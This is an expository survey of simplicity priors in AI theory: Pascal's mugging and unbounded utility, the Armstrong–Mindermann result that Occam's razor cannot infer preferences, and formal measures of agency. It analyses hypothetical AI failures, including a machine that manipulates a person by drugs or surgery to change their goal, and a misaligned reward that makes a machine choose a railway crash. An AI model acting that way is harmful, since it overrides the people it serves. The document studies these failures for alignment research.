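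A full description of the stranger's powers would take far more bits than the English phrase. But even if it took a million bits, 3^^^^3 multiplied by 2^(−1,000,000) would still be enormous, so an agent that maximises expected lives would apparently have to pay. The stranger might instead kill the people only if the agent pays, but the two possibilities would cancel only if their probabilities were almost exactly equal, and the stranger's words are at least slight evidence for one over the other.

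The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story with ordinary numbers in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). Pascal has 10 livres in his wallet, which he values as much as one happy day. He thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for the wallet. The offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, so Pascal hands the wallet over.

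This version relies on Pascal naming a probability before he hears the offer. Earlier he was more careful, putting the chance of getting back 100 livres at perhaps one in 1,000 and the chance of getting 20,000 much lower. Baumann (2009) points out in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger does not object to this reasoning. A simplicity prior allows the same caution only up to a point, because the probability of an offer cannot fall much faster than the complexity of the number in it rises. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), a hypothesis of more than 332 bits is improbable enough to offset an offer of 10^100 lives. Offsetting 10^(10^100) lives would take a hypothesis about 10^100 bits long, and nothing in the mugger's story is that complex. Yudkowsky therefore considers Bostrom's numbers too small to show the problem.

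### What a hard limit does

A computable agent might consider only programs within fixed limits on length and running time, as AIXItl does with its candidate policies. There are finitely many such programs, and each can write only a finite output, so the expected utility is finite. But the largest outcomes possible within those limits may determine every choice.

Suppose utility is again the number of bits written, and a machine writes one bit per step. Each of four hypotheses rewards only one of two acts, A or B.

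| Length of program | Steps, and bits written | Act rewarded | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 2^20 | A | 2^10 |
| 20 bits | 2^40 | B | 2^20 |
| 30 bits | 2^60 | A | 2^30 |
| 40 bits | 2^80 | B | 2^40 |

With a time limit of 2^60 steps, act A looks about a thousand times better than act B, but raising the limit to 2^80 steps reverses the ranking by about the same factor. If the pattern continues, the preferred act keeps changing as the limit rises. A faster computer would then bring the agent no closer to a correct answer, because there is no correct answer when the sum has no time limit.

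### What a time penalty does

Yudkowsky considered penalising hypotheses that need a lot of time or memory, and called this "a hack that solves the problem". Whether this works depends on the utility function. A speed prior, for example, gives weight 2^(−|p|)/t(p) to a program p that runs for t(p) steps. De Blanc's papers do not cover this prior on a machine that, as before, writes at most one bit per step, but the derivation is short.

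A program that writes ℓ(p) bits needs at least ℓ(p) steps. If utility is at most c times the number of bits written, for some constant c, the program's contribution is at most

c · ℓ(p) · 2^(−|p|)/t(p) ≤ c · 2^(−|p|).

By the Kraft inequality, these contributions add up to at most c. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 multiplies this sum by a constant, so the expected utility stays finite.

Now let utility be the binary number that the program writes. A thousand 1s in a row represent about 10^301. If a 200-bit program writes them in 10,000 steps, it still contributes more than 10^236 to the sum. In general, a program for n 1s needs about 2 log₂ n bits plus a constant and can run in time polynomial in n. Its weight therefore falls only polynomially while its utility doubles with each additional 1, so the sum diverges. The same divergence occurs for an agent that receives an unbounded reward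 as a binary number.

De Blanc's theorem does not apply to either case, because the time-penalised prior has no positive computable lower bound. The programs that output a given string of n bits have a total weight of at most 1/n. A positive computable lower bound on that weight would therefore give a computable upper bound on the output length of every halting program, and no such upper bound exists. Without the lower bound, whether expected utility converges depends on how fast utility grows compared with running time.

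If each simulated life takes at least one computational step, an agent that values lives equally is safe from the mugger under this prior. Yudkowsky questioned whether explanations that require more computation are less likely. He asked whether we should believe that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop requires less computation. A prior chosen to make expected utility converge also changes the agent's beliefs about astronomy.

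### Bounding the utility

De Blanc calls a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest remedy. It guarantees that expected utility converges without changing the agent's beliefs, and Savage's axioms of rational choice imply that utility is bounded. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow unbounded utility, but they justify maximising its expected value only for gambles with finitely many outcomes.

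A bound on utility helps only if it is low enough. If Bostrom's Pascal valued happy days equally up to a limit of 10^20, he would still give up his wallet. With a limit of 10^15 he would refuse every promise, because at his odds even the best outcome would be worth only a tenth of a day. Near the limit, additional happy days or lives count for almost nothing, which people who count every life equally find hard to accept. However, utility proportional to the number of lives favours giving up a certain future of 10^100 happy lives for a 1% chance of 10^103 and a 99% chance of extinction, a trade few people would make.

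A bounded utility function may still have no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to general utility functions and requires them to be continuous, which roughly means that sufficiently distant events make little difference. A discontinuous utility function could give an agent 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button in cycle t, and 0 for never pressing it. The agent could then always do better by waiting one more cycle before pressing, so no policy would be best.

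### Penalising large influence

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a penalty on hypotheses that give one person great influence. If a universe contains N people, only a few of them can decide the fate of all the others. The chance of being one of them is therefore of order 1/N, which offsets the N lives at stake. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty and combines it with the complexity penalty. A hypothesis about N lives then contributes about 2^(−K(N)) · (1/N) · N, and the Kraft inequality again makes the sum converge. With the leverage penalty alone, each N would contribute about 1 and the sum would diverge.

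The penalty can make an agent disregard strong evidence. If the prior probability of being able to save 10^(10^100) people is one in 10^(10^100), nothing a person could see in a lifetime, even the mugger tearing open the sky, would make the claim credible. The agent would also have to reject a simple, well-tested law of physics if it implied that humanity could create that many people. The problem disappears at the scale of the visible universe. Yudkowsky estimates a prior of about 10^(−68) for being among the early humans on whom 10^80 future centuries of life depend, and about 226 bits of evidence can overcome that.

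Such an agent might still pay the mugger after seeing the sky open. If the sight is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, the expected number of lives saved rises to about a billion, even though the agent remains almost certain that he is lying. Yudkowsky finds this suspicious and would prefer an agent that reconsiders its prior after such a sight, but he admits that he has not fully specified how. The argument for the penalty also depends on counting people who could have been in the agent's place. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* raises the case of a universe full of beings who matter morally but cannot act, where the agent's position would be no coincidence if it were the only one able to act.

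One can also penalise large stakes without Hanson's justification. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken, but concedes that some long shots would remain attractive.

### Giving up expected utility for tiny probabilities

Others keep the prior and the utility function but change the decision rule. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) argues that some probabilities are so small that they violate an implicit assumption behind expected utility theory, though it acknowledges that the cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue by having a friend advise Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities when he plans how to avoid future muggings.

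A cut-off needs a rule for grouping outcomes, since each sequence of 100 coin tosses has probability 2^(−100), and one of them is certain to occur. Under a simplicity prior, the obvious rule is to ignore each program whose weight is below the cut-off, which is just a limit on program length. In the example with acts A and B, a cut-off of 2^(−30) favours A and one of 2^(−40) favours B.

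## Inferring preferences from behaviour with a simplicity prior

The agents discussed so far are given a goal. AIXI receives its reward as a number in each cycle, and de Blanc's agents have a utility function from the start. A machine that acts on a person's behalf must first find out what the person wants, and the person's behaviour is one source of evidence. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers from behaviour a reward function that would explain it.

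Most methods for inferring preferences from behaviour assume that people choose the best action, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, and a method that treats these as deliberate choices will learn the wrong goal. One remedy is to infer the goal and the mistakes together, preferring the simplest explanation that fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this would fail even for an observer who could compute Kolmogorov complexity. They prove part of this argument and conjecture the rest.

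### A planner for every reward

Suppose a person moves between a number of states and takes one of finitely many actions in each.

- A policy π assigns an action to every state. It describes what the person does.
- A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every state. It describes what the person wants.
- A planner p is a function that turns any reward function into a policy. It describes how the person gets from wants to actions, including every bias.
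- A pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π.

The observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in states that never arise, so further observation cannot help.

A worker has three states (rested, tired and ill) and two actions (work and rest). The worker works when rested or tired and rests when ill. A friend might say that the worker would be better off resting when tired, and wants to, but never notices being tired. This explanation can be written as a pair, a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives 1 for working when rested and for resting when tired or ill, and 0 otherwise. The planner picks the action with the highest reward but treats "tired" as "rested". This pair is compatible with the worker's policy and is called the sensible pair below.

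Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner turns R into π, so any reward function can be paired with a planner that fits the observed behaviour. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. With this planner, even a reward function that gives 1 only for working while ill fits the worker's behaviour.

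If rewards can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are 3^6 = 729 reward functions for the worker and 2^3 = 8 policies. A planner assigns a policy to each reward function, so there are 8^729 planners. For any reward function, exactly one-eighth of the planners produce the worker's actual policy. An observer who gives all planners equal weight therefore learns nothing about the reward from the worker's behaviour.

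Inverse reinforcement learning also has more familiar ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but this is harmless because the order of preference stays the same. Some other ambiguities disappear if the observer watches an optimal agent in enough different environments. Watching a person in more environments does not help when the planner is unknown, because the environments can be treated as one large environment whose state records which of them the person is in, and the theorem applies to that environment too.

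A machine that does not know the reward function can also do very badly. The regret of a policy is the reward it loses compared with the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy a machine follows, there is a reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

The bound has a short proof because the negative of every reward function is also a reward function. V(π, R) is the total reward of policy π under reward function R, and M is the largest possible regret, which some policy π′ has under some reward function R′.

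1. Under R′, the regret of the machine's policy π is the best possible total minus V(π, R′).
2. Under −R′, the best policy does at least as well as π′, which gets −V(π′, R′). The regret of π is therefore at least V(π, R′) − V(π′, R′).
3. In the sum of these two amounts, V(π, R′) cancels. What remains is the best total under R′ minus V(π′, R′), which is M. At least one of the two regrets is therefore M/2 or more.

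In a single choice between an action worth 1 and one worth −1, the wrong action has a regret of 2. Choosing by coin toss has an expected regret of 1 whichever action is better, and no other rule has a lower worst-case expected regret.

### Three degenerate pairs

The usual way to avoid a result of this kind is to give simple explanations more weight, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that some of the simplest explanations are useless. They construct three such explanations from the policy itself.

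- The indifferent planner returns π for every reward function. Its partner is the reward function that is 0 everywhere.
- The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Its partner, R_π, gives 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
- The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. Its partner is −R_π.

For the worker, the three reward functions are as follows.

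| State | What the worker does | Zero reward (work / rest) | R_π (work / rest) | −R_π (work / rest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | Works | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | −1 / 0 |
| Tired | Works | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | −1 / 0 |
| Ill | Rests | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / −1 |

All three pairs reproduce the worker's behaviour exactly, but a machine that maximised the reward on the worker's behalf would act very differently under each one. With zero reward, it would have no reason to do anything. With R_π, it would help the worker carry on as before, including working when tired. With −R_π, it would keep the worker from working when rested and from resting when ill.

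Every pair of a planner p and a reward function R, including the sensible one, also has a double negative, (−p, −R), that produces the same policy. The planner −p reverses the sign of the reward function it is given and then applies p, so the two reversals cancel. In the friend's account, the double negative describes a worker who wants to rest when rested and to work when tired or ill, but who aims for the worst action instead of the best.

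### The proof about complexity

A three-state policy is too small for differences in complexity to mean much, so consider a full human policy. Let (p, R) be the simplest pair compatible with it, and suppose the shortest program for this pair is 10 million bits long.

1. Run the program to obtain p and R, and apply p to R. The result is π.
2. Build a degenerate pair from π. For the indifferent planner, the extra code is "return π whatever the input", together with a function that always returns 0. For the greedy planner, it is a search for the highest reward, together with "return 1 if this is the action that π assigns, otherwise 0".
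3. This code is the same for every person. If it takes 500 bits, each degenerate pair has a program of at most 10,000,500 bits.
4. No compatible pair has a program shorter than 10 million bits, so each degenerate pair is within 500 bits of the minimum.

Double negation works the same way. A program for (p, R) becomes a program for (−p, −R) with a few added instructions, and the same instructions turn it back. The two complexities therefore differ by at most a constant, so a simplicity prior hardly distinguishes what a person wants from its opposite.

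The proof does not depend on the values of the complexities in it, which nobody could compute. It turns one program into another by adding fixed code, and the length of that code limits how much two values of K can differ. The argument would be the same if the figure of 10 million bits were 10 billion.

The proof depends on the programming language. In a rigged language, the one-character program "0" might stand for the sensible pair, while every other pair takes at least a million bits. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages with a condition on four conversions: from any compatible pair to each of the three degenerate pairs, and from any pair to its double negative. A language is c-reasonable if none of these conversions raises the complexity of a pair by more than c bits. The rigged language fails for any c much below a million, because the double negative of the sensible pair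 takes at least a million bits, even though it only reverses two signs.

This condition is weaker than requiring the natural reference machine that Müller looked for. The language only has to express a few operations briefly, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing a sign, and any ordinary programming language can do this. How small c must be is a matter of judgement.

Even a small c allows large differences in probability. Under the prior 2^(−K), an explanation that takes 20 more bits than another starts with about a millionth of its weight. The proof therefore shows that only a few bits separate a sensible pair from its negative, not that the two are about equally probable. Those bits may reflect an arbitrary feature of the language, such as whether it has a built-in function for finding the largest or the smallest item in a list. No evidence can correct for this, because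 both pairs predict the same behaviour.

### Charging for running time

The greedy pair seems to waste computation, so a measure that takes running time into account might exclude it. To find the highest reward in a state, the greedy planner has to evaluate R_π for every action, and each evaluation runs the program for π. With 1,000 possible actions, it runs that program 1,000 times to reproduce a single decision.

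Armstrong and Mindermann consider two complexity measures that include running time. The first is a version of Levin complexity, Kt, for the programs that compute p and R. The second, KT, adds the running time itself instead of its logarithm. If π takes a million steps per decision, the greedy pair takes about a billion. This thousandfold increase adds only about 10 bits under Kt, but KT counts every extra step, which can be decisive.

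They remove the waste with two wrappers, which require that the planner receives the program for the reward function and can read its text.

1. The first wrapper, W, turns a program for π into a program for R_π. Given a state and an action, it runs π on the state, and returns 1 if the result is that action and 0 otherwise.
2. The second wrapper, W′, goes around the greedy planner. It checks whether the reward program has the form that W produces. If so, it takes out the program for π, runs it once, and returns its action.
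3. If the reward program has any other form, W′ runs the ordinary greedy search.

W′ returns the same action as the greedy planner for every reward function, so it is still a program for the greedy planner. On R_π it takes only slightly longer to run than π. The same trick works for the anti-greedy pair. It is unnecessary for the indifferent planner, which ignores the reward function and runs π.

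Penalising the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either. A penalty on the reward function alone favours the zero reward, which is as simple as a reward function can be, and a penalty on the planner alone favours the greedy planner, which is about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring the planner and reward function to have similar complexity would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But a mixed pair could still meet this requirement by using the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy planner in the rest, since this can divide the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion.

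### Is the sensible pair more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is not even close to being the simplest. If it were the simplest, the degenerate pairs would be less of a threat. They cannot state the conjecture formally, because a formal definition of "sensible" would probably solve the original problem, so they give three arguments for it.

They first point out that a sensible pair contains a lot of numerical detail. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. This effect is called anchoring, and a sensible pair has to specify how strong it is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. More generally, the pair determines how much the person loses through mistakes in every state. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail. In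 the first two, the person never makes a mistake, and in the third, the person loses exactly 1 at every step.

Anchoring also shows why a search for simple explanations may not find the bias. Suppose people offer $20 for a mug, but offer $16 + s/5 if they have just heard the number s. When s averages 50, they offer $26 on average, so random errors around $20 cannot explain the data. One explanation is that the mug is worth $20 to them and anchoring distorts their offers. Another is that they are rational and the mug is worth $16 + s/5 to someone who has just heard s. Both explanations contain the same formula, which belongs to the planner in the first and to the reward in the second, so they have nearly the same complexity.

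The second argument is that the policy alone does not determine which pair people would call sensible. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People disagree about which answers to some choice problems are rational, and may change their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also affect how people describe their own values. A particular division of behaviour into wants and mistakes therefore contains information about whoever made it, as well as the information in the policy.

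Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour, without success. Armstrong and Mindermann call this failure indicative but not a proof.

Chaitin's theorem limits how much more complex the sensible pair can be proved to be than a degenerate one. Since complexity is never negative, a proof that the gap is more than d bits would also prove that the sensible pair's own complexity exceeds d, and a formal theory cannot prove that if d is above the constant in Chaitin's theorem. A counting argument can only show what is typical. If a million yes-or-no questions about what counts as a mistake remain open once the policy is known, nearly all possible sets of answers take close to a million more bits to describe, but the set that people find sensible could be an exception.

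In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) rejects the common claim that human values are irreducibly complex. He has never met a certain cousin of Emmanuel Macron, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens things people value, such as their health. On his account, an outcome's value is what it is worth for its own sake plus the value of the difference it makes to other outcomes. If having flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and she believes that vaccination lowers her risk from 10% to 4%, then vaccination is worth 6 to her.

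This structure could make the sensible reward function much shorter than a list of everything people care about. It does less to simplify the planner, whose biases are central to the conjecture. Inferring from Miriam's vaccination that she wants to avoid flu also assumes that she acts sensibly on her beliefs. Someone who wanted flu and believed the vaccine caused it would get vaccinated too.

### Kokotajlo's reply

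Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, finds the arguments for the conjecture weak. He proposes the opposite hypothesis, that the sensible pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. If he is right, the shortest program for π would apply the sensible planner to the sensible reward function. Each degenerate pair is built from π, so its program would contain the sensible pair plus a little extra code. A search that tried pairs in order of length would therefore find the sensible pair first.

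The proof is consistent with this hypothesis, because it shows only that the degenerate pairs are near the minimum. Kokotajlo argues that the other considerations are also consistent with it. The sensible pair may be very complex, but the policy is too. The pair may also contain information that the policy lacks, but this is true of every method of producing the policy. The long search for human preferences resembles the search for the laws of physics, which is also unfinished.

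Armstrong replied with an analogy to compressed files. If one file unpacks into a picture and another unpacks into the same picture plus a second, complicated one, the latter file must be larger unless the second picture is easy to derive from the first. Similarly, the sensible pair determines both the policy and the size of the person's mistakes in every state, so it must be at least as complex as the two together. Kokotajlo answered that this assumes what Armstrong needs to show, because if the shortest program for the policy already contains the sensible pair, the mistakes add almost no complexity.

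The dispute is over how many extra bits it takes to specify the mistakes, given the shortest program for the policy, which depends on how brains produce behaviour. Armstrong takes the lack of any known simple method as evidence that the number is large. This is reasonable but weak evidence, since nobody has the shortest program for a human policy either. Kokotajlo doesn't believe his own hypothesis and claims only that the paper fails to rule it out. He expects a good theory of the brain to have many components that do not divide neatly into a planner and a reward, so people would have to debate which components a machine should serve. Occam's razor would be insufficient in that case too.

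He also objects that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain the world's history by laws and initial conditions, and this division also has degenerate versions, such as a "law" that produces the recorded history whatever the initial conditions. If such cases defeat Occam's razor for preferences, they should defeat it for physics too.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the original paper, contrasts theories of physics with accounts of preferences. No observation can distinguish general relativity from a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts, but the choice between them doesn't affect any prediction. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also agree on every prediction, yet lead to vastly different results if a machine maximises the preferences they describe. A comment under the follow-up gives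 the example of a machine that might conclude that people drink coffee by mistake, or that they avoid heroin by mistake, since those who try heroin go on to behave as if they wanted it.

The contrast is not quite so sharp, because physicists also use their laws to answer counterfactual questions. Kokotajlo gives the example of whether a nuclear launch would have followed if someone had posted the launch codes on the Internet. A law that only reproduces what happened would give the wrong answer. A better distinction is that in physics there are grounds to expect simple laws that work for any initial conditions, whereas one commenter would be astonished if people really had a reward function in their heads that drove their behaviour.

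The double negative remains a problem even if Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true. He replies that even a small twist makes an explanation more complex, so a search by length should prefer the version without it. If the reversal adds 20 bits, the prior 2^(−K) makes the sensible pair about a million times more probable than its negative. But in another reasonable language the negative could be shorter, and the observer has no behavioural evidence for choosing between the languages.

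### Looking inside the agent

Kokotajlo's hypothesis concerns how an agent produces its behaviour, which the definitions of policy and planner leave out. Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to show what this information could add. Alice holds two kings, and the five shared cards include a third king and two tens, so she has a full house. Of the 990 hands Bob might hold, only the other two tens would beat hers. But Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice can call and compare hands, or fold and give up the pot.

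Alice may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. The reward functions for these two goals are exact negatives of each other in this situation, yet Alice's decision to call is consistent with both.

| | Alice wants money | Alice wants Bob to win |
|---|---|---|
| What she uses to estimate her chance of winning | The cards | Bob's behaviour |
| Her estimate | Above 50% | Below 50% |
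| Her rule | Call if the estimate is above 50% | Call if the estimate is below 50% |
| What she does | Calls | Calls |

Someone who could read the algorithm in Alice's head could tell the two apart, even though her action is the same in both cases. This works only if the algorithm's variables represent what their names suggest. A variable labelled "probability of winning" might represent something else, and a human brain has no labels.

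In real life, an observer would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand. If she folds a winning hand, she probably wants him to win. But this inference assumes that she is competent at getting what she wants once she has the facts. An observer who allowed for an anti-greedy Alice would learn nothing about her preferences from the fold.

### Normative assumptions

People routinely infer each other's preferences from behaviour, and their conclusions often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because the assumptions concern which goals are plausible and what counts as approximately rational. They compare the need for such assumptions to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive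 what ought to be from what is.

They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will be sufficient. In his exchange with Kokotajlo, Armstrong said that excluding the three standard degenerate pairs takes only two bits of information, but warned that pairs almost as degenerate would then take their place. He thought that someone who kept adding information to exclude those as well would end up defining the sensible pair by hand.

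The assumptions matter a great deal in cases of manipulation. Suppose a machine uses drugs or brain surgery to make a person pursue a new goal. One compatible pair describes the person as rational, with a reward function that changes after the operation. Another describes someone who still wants their original goal but can no longer pursue it. Both descriptions fit the behaviour, though most people would choose the second.

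A machine that is unsure which description is right may have a reason to operate. Suppose a person left alone would achieve 0.5 on their original goal, but after the operation would achieve 1 on an easy new goal and 0.495 on the original one. If the machine gives a probability of 2% to the first description, under which the new goal counts, operating has an expected value of 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.495, or about 0.505. This is more than the 0.5 from leaving the person alone, so the machine would operate.

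*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar view of assumptions by a different argument. It holds that any method of eliciting preferences needs a theory of value, for instance about whether individual consumption or collective goods matter, and that designers should admit this instead of treating preferences as neutral data.

### What recent work can identify

Much recent work on identifying rewards avoids the theorem by assuming that the planner is known. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey such methods in economics and machine learning in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The methods usually assume a softened version of the optimal planner, in which people choose better actions more often but not always. This has worked at scale in a narrow domain. A 2024 project they cite learned route preferences from 110 million trips on Google Maps and improved the quality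 of recommended routes by 16–24%.

Even with a known planner, behaviour in one environment does not determine the reward. In Rawat and Rust's example, which is much like the greedy degenerate pair, the reward for an action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. If a tired worker works 80% of the time, working gets a reward of −0.22 and resting gets −1.61. With these rewards, the softened planner reproduces the 80% exactly.

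The full set of alternatives has a simple form. Let h be any function that assigns a number to each state, and let β be the discount factor, by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. The reward functions

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[h(next state)] − h(s)

all lead to the same behaviour as r, where E is the expected value after taking action a in state s. The function h works like a loan that the person receives on the way into a state and repays on the way out. The loans cancel, whatever the person does. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity remains however rich the data are.

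Changing the environment can remove this ambiguity. If actions now lead to different states, changes to the reward at one step may no longer cancel out later, so reward functions that used to be equivalent predict different behaviour. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two environments with sufficiently different transitions identify the reward up to a constant. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) extends the idea to a game in which the learner's own strategy creates different environments for the other player, though it aims for less than exact recovery of the reward. These results require the assumed planner to be right in every environment, an assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann drop.

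One can also fix the reward and infer the rest. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed the players wanted to win the game and inferred their beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. This assumption is normative, though hardly controversial.

No realistic model of human planning will be exactly right, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derives exact conditions under which the standard models tolerate departures from the assumed behaviour. The paper also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced those errors.

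A powerful machine that maximises a slightly wrong reward can cause a disaster. In an example from *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, by Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), a machine controls two railway switches. People value the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. A machine that has learned the first three values correctly but values the crash at 1 will choose the crash. With more switches, the machine's values could match people's in all but one of millions of settings, and it could still choose the crash.

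Cross and colleagues prove only that such value functions exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They consider a simplicity prior a natural way to estimate this likelihood, but note that the result would depend on the choice of universal machine. A condition like Armstrong and Mindermann's would limit this dependence. In the railway example, the disastrous function differs from the correct one only in giving the worst setting a value of 1. In a language that can state this change in 100 bits, the disastrous function is at most 100 bits more complex than the correct one, so it gets at least 2^(−100) of the correct function's weight. This lower bound is too small to show whether training is likely to produce the disastrous function.

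## Measuring whether a system pursues a goal

Inferring preferences from behaviour assumes that the behaviour serves some preference. People don't usually assume this about a falling stone, although they could say it "wants" to reach the ground. The philosopher Daniel Dennett treats this as a choice between explanations. In the physical stance, we predict what an object will do from the laws of physics and the way it is built, and in the intentional stance, we predict it from beliefs and desires. Several formal measures of agency compare the two kinds of explanation. They count a system as an agent to the extent that "it pursues goal G" explains its behaviour better than a mechanistic explanation of similar simplicity does.

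Orseau, McGill and Legg discuss three of Dennett's examples in *Agents and Devices* (2018). Newton's laws explain why a stone falls along a parabola, and attributing a wish to the stone does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat if it is colder than the setting" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A purely reactive system can count as an agent. The network that proposes moves for the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but describing it as a mechanism takes a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

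### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

Suppose an observer watches a system that receives inputs and returns outputs step by step. A device hypothesis gives the probability of each output directly from the inputs and outputs so far. An agent hypothesis names a goal. The observer works out which actions would best serve that goal in a model of the environment, and assumes that the system takes one of them except for occasional slips. Let M_d be the probability that a weighted average of all device hypotheses gives to the observed outputs, and M_g the same for agents. Orseau and colleagues start with equal odds, so Bayes' rule gives

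P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

The proposed ideal version uses a variant of Solomonoff's prior, in which a device with an ℓ-bit program has weight 2^(−ℓ). Weighting reward functions the same way would amount to running AIXI backwards, inferring rewards from actions.

No program can compute this version, and it also weakens the comparison between agents and devices. A planner is itself a program, so it counts as a device. If the planner takes c bits, then for every agent hypothesis with an ℓ-bit goal, some device of at most ℓ + c bits makes the same predictions. The odds in favour of an agent can therefore never exceed 2^c to 1, however long the observer watches. In a language with a built-in planner, c is only a few bits, so no behaviour would be strong evidence of agency.

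A speed prior over devices eases this problem because it gives less weight to devices that spend time planning. But agent hypotheses are still not penalized for planning time, and any device can be described as an agent with a suitable reward, so everything may now look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by giving an ℓ-bit goal the weight 2^(−2ℓ) instead of 2^(−ℓ). They offer the factor of two only as an example, and a different factor could change the classification in a close case.

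### Six paths in a grid

The experiments used neither prior. The experimenter moves a triangle up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move can depend only on its last move and on what is in front of it, which may be a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons. There are 24 such situations, and about 280 trillion ways of assigning a move to each. For each situation, the device mixture predicts moves by Laplace's rule, extended to four options. The agent mixture contains only four goals, one for each balloon, and uses Laplace's rule to estimate how often the triangle takes a best move.

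An explanation is simpler when it has less to specify. The device mixture needs 2 bits for the first move in every new situation, and the agent mixture needs 2 bits to name the balloon. The table below converts the paper's natural logarithms to bits, and a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 | About 4 in a billion |
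| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 | 99.9% |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a detour | 120.5 | 103.9 | 99.999% |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 | Below 1 in 10 million |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 93.0 | 43.7 | Nearly 100% |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 204.3 | 207.9 | 8% |

Most of these verdicts agree with common sense. The detour took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, but the blue balloon is hard to reach, and a device would need a more complicated description to get there at all. One might say that the wall-follower wants to avoid walls. That goal was not on the list, however, and a simple rule for turning already explains the path well. (The paper's own figures for this path are inconsistent, but they all favour a device by a wide margin.)

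The path with two destinations shows how much the classification depends on the model of an agent. If the model allows only a single fixed goal, the agent mixture needs 132.9 bits, so the triangle would count as a device. It counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues added a model in which the goal can change, with probability 1/(t+1) at step t.

The formula also gives a misleading result for the random path. Encoding the 100 moves as random guesses would take exactly 200 bits, which is fewer than either explanation takes. The formula still gives the device explanation a probability of 92%, because it compares only those two explanations.

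The observer also has to know the map, the possible goals and the boundary between the system and its surroundings. A triangle that always went to an unmarked corner would match none of these goals, and the observer might classify it as a device for that reason alone. Orseau and colleagues did not test whether people would classify the paths the same way.

### Scoring every possible utility function

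Without a list of goals, one must consider every computable utility function, and a short description of the behaviour is not enough to identify a goal among them. *Goals and short descriptions* points out that most lookup tables, which list an action for every observation, have no short program, whereas a trained policy can be described by a training algorithm and a reward. But a policy that always takes the same action has an even shorter program, and it may not pursue any goal.

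Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, proposes a score that also depends on how hard it is to do as well as the system does. She developed it for PreDCA, a proposed protocol in which an AI would work out its user's utility function and act on it. As *PreDCA*, an overview of the protocol, states the formula, the probability that a program G has the utility function U is

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr(π∼ξ)[U(π) ≥ U(G*)].

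G* is the policy that G follows, U(π) is the expected utility of a policy π, and ξ is a distribution from which policies are drawn at random. The numerator favours simple utility functions. The denominator is the chance that a random policy does at least as well as G, and it is small if G is unusually good at achieving U. Taking logarithms gives a score in bits:

score(U) = −log₂ Pr(π∼ξ)[U(π) ≥ U(G*)] − K(U).

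Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses the first term on its own, with losses instead of utilities, to measure a program's intelligence relative to a given goal.

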